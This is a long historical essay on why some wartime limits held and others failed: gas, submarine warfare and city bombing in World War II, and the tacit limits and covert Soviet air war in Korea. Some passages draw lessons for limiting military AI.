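Later that year the British commander in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia and suggested threatening to retaliate. The War Office refused because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat, and feared that Germany would see an empty threat as weakness. It decided that if Italy used gas, British officials should keep quiet about it.

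In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports that Soviet forces had used gas, and twelve German soldiers had mustard burns. Headquarters conceded that a single gas bomb might have fallen, but otherwise ignored the reports. When the Soviet Union captured a German manual on attacking with gas and accused Germany of preparing for gas warfare, Germany quickly announced that the manual was only a training guide.

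Stalin was still worried in 1942 and asked Churchill for help. Churchill promised that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, the Allies would use it against Germany. This alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who could not check a Soviet report of a gas attack and thought the promise might lead straight to gas warfare. In June, President Roosevelt publicly warned Japan that the United States would retaliate if Japan kept using gas against China. A year later he extended the warning to all the Axis powers and said the United States would not use gas first.

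German chemists discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936, and a German factory eventually made about 12,000 tonnes of it. Nerve agents stop muscles from working properly, including those used for breathing, and are far deadlier than mustard gas. The Allies had no comparable weapon and did not find out about Germany's until the last weeks of the war. According to postwar accounts, Otto Ambros of the chemical company IG Farben told Hitler in May 1943 that the Allies probably knew about nerve agents too, because scientists had published the underlying chemistry, and that they could make more gas than Germany. German restraint may therefore have depended partly on Ambros's mistake about nerve agents, which an inspection of Allied stocks would have corrected.

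In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in case Germany started a gas war. The gas spread through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and drifted over the town. About a thousand civilians died at Bari, along with soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies imposed strict censorship and let doctors describe the injuries only in general terms. Once they realised the secret would come out, they prepared a statement admitting the accident and repeating that they would not use gas first. Keeping stocks for retaliation had created the risk that an accident would look like first use.

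At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied depot and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that this was an accident. The German commander believed him, although a lie would have put the Germans at a disadvantage.

In July 1944, while German flying bombs were falling on London, Churchill asked his military advisers to assess coldly whether using gas on Germany would be worthwhile. He thought moral objections were absurd. His planners saw some use for gas if the Allied advance stalled in France or Italy, but the chiefs of staff opposed the idea. Legro attributes much of this opposition to the Royal Air Force (RAF), which did not want gas to take bomber space from the explosives and incendiaries it trusted. Churchill was not persuaded but gave way, complaining that he could not take on the clergy and the military at once. The RAF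 did prepare to retaliate, building up its gas bombs in 1943–44 and listing German cities to attack if Germany used gas first.

Germany tried to avoid breaking the limit on gas in 1945 even though it was losing, unlike the losing side in the earlier worked example, which broke a limit first because it had less to lose. The German armed forces gave chemical stocks priority on scarce transport. They moved the stocks rather than destroying them, in case this released gas and gave the Allies an excuse to use gas themselves. On 18 April an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the surrounding twenty kilometres. The military then recommended telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused.

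Germany may have held back from the gamble expected of a losing side because gas could no longer have won it the war. Hitler's officers also had more reason for caution than he did, since many could hope to survive the defeat and would then have to answer to the victors. The historian Frederic Brown suggested that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks near the end and that his subordinates did not carry them out. If so, the limit on gas held in the last weeks of the war because officers disobeyed.

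### Where people did use gas

Some countries used gas against enemies who could not reply in kind. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1936 and Japan used it in China, but neither used it against British or American forces. Roosevelt never carried out his threat to retaliate on China's behalf. British reports from 1942 left little doubt that Japan was using gas, but the army preferred to ignore them because retaliation might bring Japanese gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

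Germany murdered people with gas for most of the war. From 1940 it used carbon monoxide to kill disabled patients. In camps such as Treblinka and Auschwitz it killed millions of people, most of them Jews, with engine exhaust or the pesticide Zyklon B. The limit on gas protected armies and cities that could retaliate, but not these prisoners.

According to Petersen, the Polish underground army carried out 6,410 attacks with chemical and biological weapons behind German lines between April 1943 and July 1944. Poland's government in exile considered this army part of the Polish armed forces. A report for one month lists 766 uses of poison and 87 poisoned parcels. Britain's Special Operations Executive, which supported resistance movements, had supplied some of the poison. Petersen considers the attacks a breach of the Geneva Protocol, since Germany had not used such weapons against Poland's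 forces, but they did not lead to gas warfare at the front. They were secret and usually small, and a poisoned parcel looked very different from the gas clouds that both sides had in mind when they promised restraint.

### How the limit on submarines failed

The rules on submarines looked stronger than the rules on gas. They became international law in 1930, and the major powers, including Germany, reaffirmed them in 1936. They barred submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people on board. To do this, a submarine might have to wait on the surface, where aircraft and other ships could attack it.

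Hitler wanted to keep the rules on submarine warfare at first, because unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War. German submarines went to sea with orders to follow the rules, and their commander, Karl Dönitz, repeated the orders by radio on 3 September 1939. That evening one of his captains, Lemp, torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, and 112 people died. Lemp said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser zigzagging without lights, but the evening was clear and the liner had its lights on and was not zigzagging.

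Legro doubts that Lemp meant to sink a passenger ship, and blames his training. Dönitz had taught his crews to be aggressive and never to miss a chance, and had built their tactics around attacks on trade. On the eve of war, the crews needed special instructions on how to follow the rules. When news of the sinking reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy were sure that no German submarine could have done it, and only Dönitz thought one might have.

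Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the rules. German submariners cited these measures when they asked for freedom to attack. In late September a naval staff officer suggested giving captains "silent approval" to sink darkened ships in waters that only British vessels used, provided the captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that this never became an order. By October Germany was attacking most British shipping without restriction anyway.

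British submarines behaved differently. The navy saw battleships as its main weapon and submarines as scouts that might occasionally hit a warship. In the first days of the war, a British submarine mistakenly sank another British submarine. In December the submarine *Salmon* came within 2,000 yards of the German liner *Bremen*, surfaced, and ordered it to stop for a search, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, and the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it. Britain did not attack German merchant ships without restriction until the spring of 1940.

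### How the limit on bombing failed

No treaty covered bombing, but Britain and Germany had agreed at the start of the war to spare undefended civilians. Historians still argue about whether the German raids on Warsaw and Rotterdam broke this agreement or hit cities that counted as defended.

The usual account is that a navigation error set off the reprisals that ended the limit on bombing cities. On 24 August 1940 twelve German bombers, looking for aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London, flew too far and bombed the city, doing light damage and killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day and sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin, and more reprisals followed.

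Legro disagrees with this account in two ways. First, the limit had already ended in May. British bombers hit Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May, perhaps by accident, and bombed it again, along with Aachen, three nights later. On 15 May the British government officially approved a bombing offensive, which hit the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre. Germany did not retaliate, and Hitler is said to have dismissed the first raids as the work of somebody who had lost his head. By August, only a narrower limit on bombing capital cities remained.

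Second, Churchill had reason to suspect that the raid on London was an accident and may have been looking for an excuse to bomb Berlin. Twelve aircraft were too few for a deliberate attack on a capital. British codebreakers may have known that Hitler had forbidden such attacks, but that claim rests on one uncorroborated interview. In July Churchill had asked about bombing Berlin and given 1 September as a planning date, although he described this as a way of answering an attack on London. The German air force transferred the crews to the infantry for bombing London by mistake.

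The German and British air forces had prepared for different kinds of war. German plans put destroying enemy air power first, supporting the army and navy second, and bombing the enemy's economy and cities last. The RAF had taught since the 1920s that bombing could win a war by itself. Its first peacetime chief, Hugh Trenchard, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times as important as the physical damage. RAF intelligence reported, apparently with little evidence, that early British raids were badly shaking German morale.

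Churchill had doubted this theory for years, but on 8 July 1940 he wrote that Britain must overwhelm Germany with heavy bombers, "without which I do not see a way through". France had fallen, and the British army had lost most of its equipment there. Britain had few other ways to hit Germany, so the RAF's beliefs mattered more, but the bombers could still have attacked the invasion fleet or helped to fight submarines.

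### Why the limit on gas lasted

Fear of retaliation is the best single explanation of where states used gas. Italy and Japan used it against enemies who could not retaliate with gas, but not against enemies who could. Although Legro usually stresses other causes, his *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000) says that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least Germany's armed forces.

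Yet both sides also expected retaliation for bombing cities, and they bombed them anyway. Overy calls this a paradox in his EuropeNow review and suggests that people feared gas more than other weapons for reasons that are still unclear. Part of the answer may be that retaliation does little to deter an air force that expects its own bombing to break the enemy first, and few commanders had such hopes for gas.

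Lack of preparation helps to explain why gas went unused in the early years of the war. Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest chemical weapons and was running short of raw materials, and its quick victories with tanks and aircraft made gas less urgent. But by 1944 Germany had thousands of tonnes of tabun and the RAF had a list of target cities, and still neither side used gas. The British army's lack of preparation was also partly a choice, because its officers disliked the weapon, the civilian chemists who came with it, and technical soldiering in general.

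Gas was also poorly suited to Germany's way of fighting. Its army wanted to break through quickly and surround the enemy. Gas shells would have clogged supply lines, and soldiers who inhaled gas often survived and needed intensive care. Using gas in an attack required central control, but the German army let junior officers decide how to carry out their orders.

But gas was more useful to a defender, because it could slow an advancing army. Churchill considered it in 1940 for that reason, and by 1944 Germany was the defender on every front. Mobile warfare therefore explains why gas stayed unused much better for the years of German victories than for the years of retreat. By then, fear of retaliation probably mattered more, because Allied aircraft could reach almost any German city.

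The special stigma attached to gas seems to have mattered, since other weapons that caused just as much suffering were still used. Moral revulsion cannot explain the German government's restraint, given what it did in the camps. Revulsion may have mattered more in London and Washington, but it did not stop the firebombing of Tokyo or the use of atomic bombs. American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some American leaders thought gassing them there would be illegitimate.

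Law does not explain which limits held either. Britain and Germany had both accepted a treaty on submarine warfare, and that limit failed first. Italy used gas on Ethiopia despite having ratified the protocol, while the United States refrained from using gas without having ratified it. Morrow (2014), in *Order within Anarchy*, finds that warring states in the twentieth century kept the laws of war better, and reciprocated more, when both had ratified them. Submarines were an exception to that pattern. The protocol set a clear limit on gas, but a government that thought its survival was at stake might still have broken it. Overy argues that Britain and America worried about world opinion but might have used gas anyway if they had thought it necessary.

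None of these explanations fully accounts for how leniently each side treated apparent breaches of the restraint on gas. Under strict tit for tat, Germany would have retaliated with gas after Jasło in 1939, and both governments would have had further occasions to retaliate. Instead they doubted reports or covered them up, and they accepted excuses. By contrast, British leaders assumed the worst after the sinking of the *Athenia* and the raid on London.

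### Legro's test of military culture

Legro attributes this contrast to military culture, the beliefs within an armed force about the right way to fight. When a forbidden method fits those beliefs, officers plan for it, treat enemy accidents as attacks, and press for escalation. When it does not, they play down incidents and help keep the limit. In 1942 Hugh Dowding, who had led the RAF's fighters in the Battle of Britain, wrote in a draft article that Britain should drop mustard gas on Germany, but the chiefs of staff made him remove the suggestion.

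His 1994 article compares culture with three other explanations for why accidents and misunderstandings sometimes cause escalation and sometimes don't. It covers seven incidents or sets of incidents: three involving submarines, two bombing and two gas.

| Explanation | What drives escalation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Chance errors in confused fighting | 2 of 6 |
| Security dilemma | Fear that waiting will let the enemy strike first | 2 of 6 |
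| Military routine | Armed forces use whatever they have prepared | 3 of 7 |
| Military culture | Armed forces use what fits their idea of war | 7 of 7 |

Gas was the hardest case for the three rival explanations because all three predicted escalation, which never came. They predicted it because gas worked best as a surprise, both sides had stocks and trained troops, and the fighting was confused. (Legro draws no clear prediction from friction or the security dilemma for the sinking of the British submarine.)

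In 1996 Legro published a broader test, covering why states chose to keep or break a limit as well as how they reacted to accidents. He compared two predictions for each of eight national decisions on submarines, bombing and gas. The first was that a state would favour escalation when the balance of advantage was on its side, meaning that it stood to gain more than its enemy from unrestricted use. The second was that it would follow the culture of its armed forces. By his coding, the first prediction was correct for three decisions and the second for seven.

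Germany's submarine campaign is one case that the balance of advantage fails to explain. Germany started the war with 26 ocean-going submarines, and only about a third could be on station at any time. Dönitz thought he needed 300. A government weighing advantage should have waited until it had more boats before allowing unrestricted attacks, particularly as they risked angering the United States. Yet the navy pressed for these attacks and was soon allowed to make them.

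On 7 May 1940 Churchill opposed unrestricted British bombing because Germany was stronger in the air. Eight days later his new government approved attacks on the Ruhr, although the balance in the air had not moved in Britain's favour. By that reasoning, Britain should have kept the limit.

The British decision can be read more simply as an act of desperation. Germany had invaded France and the Low Countries on 10 May, the day Churchill became prime minister, and the Allies were soon losing badly. A government facing defeat may accept an unfavourable exchange of bombing because its other options are worse. Legro measures advantage by which side would do better in an unrestricted air war, so he can overlook the effect of a government expecting to lose the whole war. On this reading, culture helps to explain why a desperate Britain turned to bombing. Desperation does not explain the German submarine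 decision, however, as Germany had just conquered Poland.

Tossing a coin for each decision would get at least seven of the eight right only about 3.5% of the time. But that figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because the decisions were not independent (Britain's choices were partly responses to Germany's) and the person judging each country's culture already knew what the country had done.

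The coding is also debatable in places. Legro counts Germany's air force as uninterested in bombing cities, while the historian Williamson Murray argues that it did emphasise strategic bombing. If Murray is right, a prediction based on culture would be wrong about German restraint in May 1940. The RAF's outlook was fairly compatible with gas, and Legro attributes its lack of interest partly to the army's control of gas research. British submarines began unrestricted attacks in 1940 without any obvious change in the navy's beliefs. Yes-or-no coding also does not easily represent a country that keeps a limit for seven months and then drops it.

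Legro left out cases in which the enemy could not retaliate, such as Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China. That makes sense for a study of mutual restraint, but because every state in the sample faced an enemy that could hit back, fear of retaliation cannot explain the differences between them, however important it was. The test therefore supports the limited conclusion that, among enemies that could all retaliate, the beliefs of their armed forces helped to decide which limits lasted. It does not show that the limit on gas would have held without the threat of retaliation, and Ethiopia suggests that it would not.

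### The conditions for restraint

The most important reason gas stayed unused was that nobody expected first use to be decisive. Gas had failed to break the stalemate of the First World War, although its supporters had promised the German army that it would. A surprise attack would still have had an advantage. General Ochsner, who ran Germany's chemical warfare, said that an attacker could choose the time and place while a defender struggled to stay protected everywhere. But both sides had masks and stocks of gas, and would have survived to retaliate. By contrast, the two limits that failed were on methods that an influential service believed could win the war. Dönitz thought that enough submarines could defeat Britain, and the RAF thought that enough bombers could defeat Germany.

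Each side also had to believe that the other could retaliate, even if it was wrong about the details. Germany wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too, and this helped keep gas unused. More openness might have weakened the limit by showing Hitler that he had a weapon the Allies could not match. This is a problem for proposals to base restraint on inspection, which may reassure rivals who are equal but can also show one side that it is ahead.

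The services that would have used gas did not much want it, and this may be the condition that AI is least likely to meet. An RAF commander in 1944 thought gas took space from better bombs, whereas AI improves the accuracy of weapons that armies already like and makes them easier to use. An army might be less attached to a self-improving system in a distant laboratory, but generals would have little say over it if political leaders thought it could win the war.

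Finally, governments had time to investigate an incident and could recover if they misjudged it. When the German command decided that the attack at Jasło was unauthorised, it risked only a few more casualties if it was wrong. At Anzio a local commander could accept his enemy's word and still put his men in masks. Governments might be able to respond as patiently to a small breach of a limit on autonomous weapons. But if one side detected what looked like a secret effort to build self-improving AI, it could lose the war while waiting for better evidence, so it would have much less reason to assume an honest mistake.

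## How the limits of the Korean War were set, kept and hidden

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950 and nearly conquered it. An American-led United Nations (UN) force drove the invaders back and in October crossed the 38th parallel, the line of latitude dividing the two countries. As the UN force neared the Yalu River, North Korea's border with China, Chinese troops entered the war and pushed it back into the South. The front barely moved after mid-1951, and the fighting ended with an armistice in July 1953. Inside Korea the two sides fought as hard as the armies of the world wars had, but neither ordered attacks outside the peninsula.

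### What each side left alone

In a later book, *Arms and Influence*, Schelling lists the limits on both sides. The United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons. The Communist side did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb South Korea, including the vital port of Pusan, and it attacked American ships only with shore guns.

The list is slightly oversimplified. *Within Limits*, an official history of the US Air Force in Korea (Thompson and Nalty, 1996), reports that North Korean aircraft attacked two airfields near Seoul in the first week of the war. The raids ended because American aircraft destroyed the North Korean air force that summer, so their end is not evidence of restraint.

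China also lacked the means at first. In October 1950 its air force had about 200 combat aircraft and a single regiment of bombers. Soviet help later gave it as many as 1,000 jet fighters, but its MiG-15s had a short range, and American bombers cratered airfields in North Korea that would have brought the MiGs closer to the front. The Soviet Union had bombers that could reach Japan, but both it and China had good reason to expect retaliation. Thompson and Nalty think the United States would almost certainly have bombed the air bases in Manchuria, the part of China across the Yalu, if Chinese aircraft had attacked UN troops from them.

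| Limit | Could the side have broken it? | Most likely reason it held |
|---|---|---|
| No American bombing of China | Yes | Fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union |
| No American nuclear weapons | Yes | The same fear, alarm among allies and doubts about targets |
| No attacks on bases in Japan | The Soviet Union could; China barely | Fear of retaliation |
| No attacks on ships beyond the range of shore guns | The Soviet Union could; China and North Korea barely | Fear of retaliation, and lack of means |
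| No bombing of Pusan | The Soviet Union could; China with difficulty | Lack of means, and later fear of retaliation |

The American limit on bombing China is the clearest case of deliberate restraint. *Sanctuary in the Korean War* (Bellamy, 2012), by a US Air Force officer, attributes it to the government's wish to avoid a war with the Soviet Union in Europe. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, told senators in 1951 that his aircraft could devastate China's cities, but that the losses would leave too few to deter the Soviet Union.

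General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN force, complained about the enemy's sanctuary in Manchuria, but he had one too. His bombers flew from Japan and Okinawa, and his supplies came through Pusan, all without serious danger from the air. Each side would have lost a valuable sanctuary if these limits had collapsed.

The limit on nuclear weapons was less secure. On the first weekend of the war Vandenberg raised the possibility of using atomic bombs on Soviet air bases, and President Truman asked only for plans. On 30 November 1950, with UN troops in retreat, Truman told reporters that there had "always been active consideration" of using the bomb. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington for reassurance. Meanwhile MacArthur's staff began listing possible targets in China and the Soviet Union.

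Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, was more willing to use the bomb, and he made sure that Beijing heard this. By the end of May 1953 his administration had concluded that any greater military pressure would extend the war to China, and that attacking China would require atomic weapons. The armistice came in July, before he had to decide whether to use them. His threat may have helped to bring about the armistice, but so may Stalin's death in March, because the new Soviet leaders wanted calmer relations with the West.

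The war strengthened the tradition of not using nuclear weapons, which Schelling thought set them apart from other weapons. He pointed out that a government that wanted to be free to use them in later wars would have had good reason to use them in Korea, even without any military need.

### Why the Yalu held and the 38th parallel did not

The limit at the Yalu began with an American order. On 29 June 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, accepted the bombing of North Korea but insisted that aircraft stay inside the peninsula. The American air commander in the region, General George Stratemeyer, passed the order to his crews on 3 July. In *Limited War, Unlimited Targets* (2012), the historian Taewoo Kim finds that the crews kept to it fairly well until the armistice.

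The United States was being prudent rather than repaying Chinese restraint, because China was not yet in the war. The limit became mutual only after Chinese and Soviet aircraft began fighting from Manchuria. Each side then had bases that the other could have attacked but chose not to.

The 38th parallel was also marked on everyone's map, yet North Korea crossed it in June, the UN force in October and the Chinese army that winter, because each government thought it could win the war on the other side. Schelling's theory explains how enemies find a line, but even an obvious line will not stop a government that expects to win by crossing it.

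China tried to make the 38th parallel a limit. In early October its premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would enter the war if American troops crossed it. According to a US Army history reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, the Chinese foreign ministry also gave a blunt public warning three days before the first Chinese divisions entered Korea. By then American troops were already in the North.

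Washington dismissed the warnings as propaganda. On 15 October MacArthur assured Truman that if the Chinese came south there would be "the greatest slaughter". Three days later American airmen saw a hundred fighters parked at An-tung, just across the Yalu. Stratemeyer mistook this real warning for a bluff because the United States was so clearly avoiding incidents at the border. He thought China felt safe parking the fighters there to make its threats look credible.

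China also hid the best evidence that it was serious. Its soldiers marched at night and stayed under cover by day. By the beginning of November, as many as 180,000 of them were in Korea, while MacArthur's staff believed there were about 17,000. Secrecy let China surprise the Americans, but a visible army might have stopped the American advance without a battle.

After sharp attacks in late October and early November, the Chinese troops broke off contact for about three weeks. MacArthur took this as a chance to finish the war. At a Pentagon meeting on 21 November, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Situation in Korea* (1950), Robert Lovett of the Defense Department said MacArthur had given no indication that he could not accomplish his mission. MacArthur attacked on 24 November, and the next night the Chinese struck back with about 300,000 men. On 26 November, MacArthur's intelligence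 chief was still suggesting that the enemy might withdraw and "find sanctuary behind the Yalu River", quoted in Korean War Online's *Facing New Dilemmas*.

Schelling thinks China entered the war mainly to stop the United States from conquering all of Korea. No American breach of the limits provoked the attack. The United States could have respected the border perfectly and still have ended up fighting China, because keeping a limit on how a war is fought does not reassure an enemy who is about to lose the war.

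### Breaches that both sides could let pass

American aircraft attacked Chinese or Soviet territory three times before China entered the war. On 27 August two fighters mistook the airfield at An-tung for one on the Korean side of the river and strafed it. On 22 September a bomber sent to a Korean border town hit the railway yard at An-tung instead. On 8 October two lost pilots repeatedly strafed a Soviet airfield at Sukhaya Rechka, about 60 miles beyond the Korean border, and damaged the aircraft parked there, according to the Korean War Educator.

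When China complained to the UN about the August attacks, the United States replied that it had strictly forbidden its pilots to cross the border and had no evidence that they had done so. In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council (1950), it added that it would welcome an on-site investigation. After the attack on the Soviet airfield, the air force moved the fighter group's commander to a headquarters post and put the two pilots before a court martial, which acquitted them.

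Neither China nor the Soviet Union retaliated for these attacks. All three were small and could plausibly have been mistakes, so a government that wanted to stay out of the war could protest and do nothing more.

Letting breaches pass had helped Moscow keep the war small, but it had also made the Soviet Union look less willing to fight than it was. Lineer (1993), in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, describes how American intelligence officers took the lack of a Soviet response to the October attack and to an air clash in September as further evidence that Moscow would stay out of the fighting. A briefing book for Truman gave the same view on 12 October. Within a month, Soviet pilots were in combat over Korea.

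Once MiGs began flying from Manchuria, American airmen wanted to chase them back across the border. The MiGs could climb high on their own side of the river, dive on American bombers, and escape into Manchuria. General Earle Partridge, Stratemeyer's main subordinate in Korea, asked at the beginning of November to pursue them and bomb their airfields. MacArthur refused at first but soon protested about the MiGs' sanctuary himself. America's European allies feared a violent response from China or the Soviet Union, and Washington never authorised its pilots to cross.

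Some pilots crossed into China anyway when they were close behind a MiG. China could tolerate this more easily than a bombing raid, since a few fighters that left within minutes did little damage on the ground. The limit in practice was therefore looser than the official one. Both sides seem to have cared more about attacks on targets in China than about flights over it.

In June 1952 the United States tested the limit from the Korean side of the border by attacking North Korea's hydroelectric plants, some of which also supplied Manchuria. It had spared them for most of the war. After the armistice talks stalled over the return of prisoners, the American chiefs of staff persuaded Truman to approve an attack that included the huge Sui-ho plant on the Yalu. Over four days, more than 1,200 flights wrecked 11 of the 17 plants they attacked. North Korea lost nearly all its electricity for two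 weeks, and Manchuria lost almost a quarter of its supply.

This was deliberate, and it hurt China directly. On the first day of the raids, most of the 250 MiGs at An-tung flew deeper into Manchuria, apparently to escape an attack on their own airfield. But the bombs fell in Korea, and China did not respond by attacking Japan or Pusan. Because the limit was a border, the United States could do China serious harm without crossing it. The raids were meant to advance the talks, but they produced no progress.

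### Leaders and their own commanders

Many threats to these limits came from a government's own forces. MacArthur approved the first bombing of North Korea on 29 June 1950, a day before Truman's permission reached him. Truman had decided on the same step, so no quarrel followed, but MacArthur had expanded the war without knowing whether the president agreed.

In August the State Department, worried about Rashin, a North Korean port less than 20 miles from Soviet territory, insisted that bombers attack it only in clear weather, when crews could see their target. Nobody told the general in charge of the bombers. His crews aimed by radar through thick cloud and scattered their bombs around the outskirts. Washington then took Rashin off the target list.

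The most dangerous moment came on 5 November, after the first clashes with Chinese troops. MacArthur ordered his air force to destroy the Korean ends of the bridges over the Yalu, where a small error would put bombs on Chinese soil. He mentioned the order in a routine report hours before the aircraft were due to take off, and Washington might have noticed too late if Stratemeyer had not warned Vandenberg separately. Truman halted the raid and asked for an explanation. MacArthur replied that delay could lead to the destruction of his army, and Truman let the raid go ahead.

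On 8 November nine bombers attacked the two bridges at An-tung. They had to follow the river to stay out of Chinese airspace, and Chinese guns kept them above 18,000 feet. They failed to destroy either bridge. Truman had kept control of the decision, but he had to rely on the judgement of the general who wanted the raid.

MacArthur believed that a country at war should fight for victory with everything it had. In March 1951 he learned that Truman was about to offer talks, and he wrecked the plan by publicly telling China to choose between surrender and defeat. In April a Republican congressman read out a letter in which MacArthur had written that there was "no substitute for victory". Truman dismissed MacArthur a few days later, with the agreement of the chiefs of staff.

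MacArthur lost his command for disobeying an order not to make unauthorised public statements about the war, not for breaking the limit on bombing China, which he had kept. But his repeated demands to widen the war gave the enemy reason to doubt that the United States would keep it in Korea. His successor, General Matthew Ridgway, also wanted to bomb Rashin. He asked Truman first and waited for clear skies, and in August 1951 the bombers put 97% of their bombs inside the railway yard.

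The limit was less firm than the quarrel between Truman and MacArthur suggests. During the retreat of late 1950, the chiefs of staff had considered a strategy much like MacArthur's as a last resort if the Chinese overran Korea. They opposed him in 1951 partly because the front had held. Truman's control over his commanders kept the war limited while the United States could accept the result, but nobody knows what he would have ordered if his army had been forced out of Korea.

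In November 1950 Truman needed only one warning, a few hours ahead, to stop the bombers before they took off. To keep a wartime limit on AI, a government would have to control more than its generals. A private company or an intelligence agency might develop self-improving AI, and the government's leaders might find out about the breach only after the work was well under way.

### The air war that both governments hid

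American and Soviet pilots fought each other over North Korea from November 1950 until 1953, and neither government told its public. The political scientist Austin Carson explains why in his article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and his book *Secret Wars* (2018).

The Soviet Union secretly sent MiG-15s to An-tung in August 1950 and gave them North Korean or Chinese markings, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley*. Soviet commands kept their pilots away from the sea and the front line, where UN forces might have captured a pilot who bailed out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* reports that Stalin personally barred Ivan Kozhedub, the leading Soviet ace of the Second World War, from combat missions because he was too famous.

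These precautions did not fool the Americans for long. RallyPoint's *Korean War* quotes an American who listened to Soviet ground controllers directing Soviet pilots against American ones and remembered it as "our own little war with the Soviets". By late 1951 American intelligence memos described a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union, with as many as 30,000 Russians physically involved and more than 150 of their aircraft in daily combat (Winter-Levy 2019, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of Carson's book). Estimates of how many Soviet personnel served in the war, including anti-aircraft crews, range from 40,000 to 70,000.

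Moscow had obvious reasons to hide its part in the war. Washington's reasons for helping are less obvious, since it could have embarrassed Moscow by publishing what it knew. Carson thinks both governments feared being pushed into a much larger war, and that secrecy reduced this danger by keeping their own publics from demanding revenge for clashes. In Carson's view, secrecy also let each government signal its intentions to the other. The Soviet Union showed that it cared enough about North Korea to risk its pilots, but its use of disguise showed that it did not want an open war with the United States, which signalled through its silence that it did not want one either.

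Carson calls this "tacit collusion". He borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theatre. The two powers acted on stage, in front of their publics, as if only Koreans, Chinese and UN troops were fighting, but backstage they broke that limit every day.

Lineer, an American army officer, had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with fewer documents. He supposes that Truman's advisers had three choices: reveal the Soviet role and face demands for war with the Soviet Union, do nothing and hope the news did not leak, or actively conceal it. The State Department did coordinate a policy of avoiding publicity, but the reasoning is Lineer's reconstruction, not a record of what the advisers said.

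Carson's evidence is stronger because he uses declassified intelligence records and newly available accounts of the Soviet pilots' war. He also applies the theory to covert fighting in Spain, Vietnam and Afghanistan. The theory correctly explains both the decision and the reasons for it in 12 of the 16 interventions he examines.

Washington's silence is particularly hard to explain as ordinary military secrecy, because Moscow already knew where its own pilots were. But publishing the proof would have revealed to Moscow that the Americans were listening to its radios, and the wish to protect that source may account for some of the silence.

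The secrecy outlasted the war by decades. On 18 November 1952 an American naval pilot, Royce Williams, shot down four Soviet fighters. He was 97 when he received the Navy Cross for it, according to a news report quoted by Isegoria.

China's intervention was far too large to hide, so Beijing called its soldiers volunteers, which nobody believed. Carson thinks that even a transparent denial can help to limit a war, because a government that refuses to admit what everyone knows shows that it does not want to escalate. Dan Reiter, one of the reviewers in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), replies that nobody has properly explained why such a denial should matter so much. He also notes that governments may choose secrecy only when a small force is enough. China needed a huge army to save North Korea, so it fought openly and accepted the risk that the United States would attack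 its territory.

Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, doubts that elected leaders have as much to gain from secrecy as Carson assumes. A president who fights in secret may look weak to voters who would have supported open action, and may look dishonest if the secret comes out. She also suggests that dictators may be more likely both to take risks and to hide them, which could make it seem that escalation risk causes secrecy. Carson replies that leaders as different as Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all used covert intervention.

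John Schuessler's objection is more relevant to a war between the United States and China. He asks why leaders should find a larger war so hard to avoid if it would be disastrous for everyone. Carson answers that they fear a series of reprisals could escalate into one by accident. Schuessler suspects that the stakes mattered more, and that the great powers hid these interventions because they could accept losing those wars. He expects no such restraint in a war over Taiwan, where both the United States and China would have far more to lose.

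The Korean War only partly supports Schuessler's argument. The United States settled for a draw, as one would expect of a country with moderate interests. But China sent hundreds of thousands of men to fight beside its own border, which suggests that its stakes were high, and it still kept the war inside Korea. Schuessler is probably right that shared secrecy would be much harder to maintain over Taiwan, but other limits might still be possible.

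Another problem with extending Carson's theory to AI is that a government could not safely overlook a secret enemy project to build self-improving AI. The Americans could keep quiet about the Soviet pilots because those pilots were not winning the war.

Exposure is also more likely now. Winter-Levy points to commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators such as the research group Bellingcat, which helped identify the Russian agents who poisoned a former spy in Britain. Two governments might still agree to overlook a clash seen on millions of phones, but their publics would know about it.

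### The cities that the limits did not protect

The limits on the war did little to protect the people of North Korea. At first Washington told its airmen to hit only military targets and forbade them to firebomb cities. Kim argues that many civilians died even in those early months because the bombers were inaccurate. He relies partly on North Korean reports, whose writers had reason to exaggerate, but also on the American air force's records of where its bombs fell.

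MacArthur abandoned the distinction when China entered the war. On 5 November 1950 he ordered the bombing of every town, village and factory between the front and the Yalu, except Rashin and the hydroelectric plants. Three days later, 70 bombers dropped more than 500 tons of firebombs on Sinuiju, the Korean town across the river from An-tung, and destroyed about 60% of it. Nine other bombers attacked the bridges between the two towns during the raid but missed.

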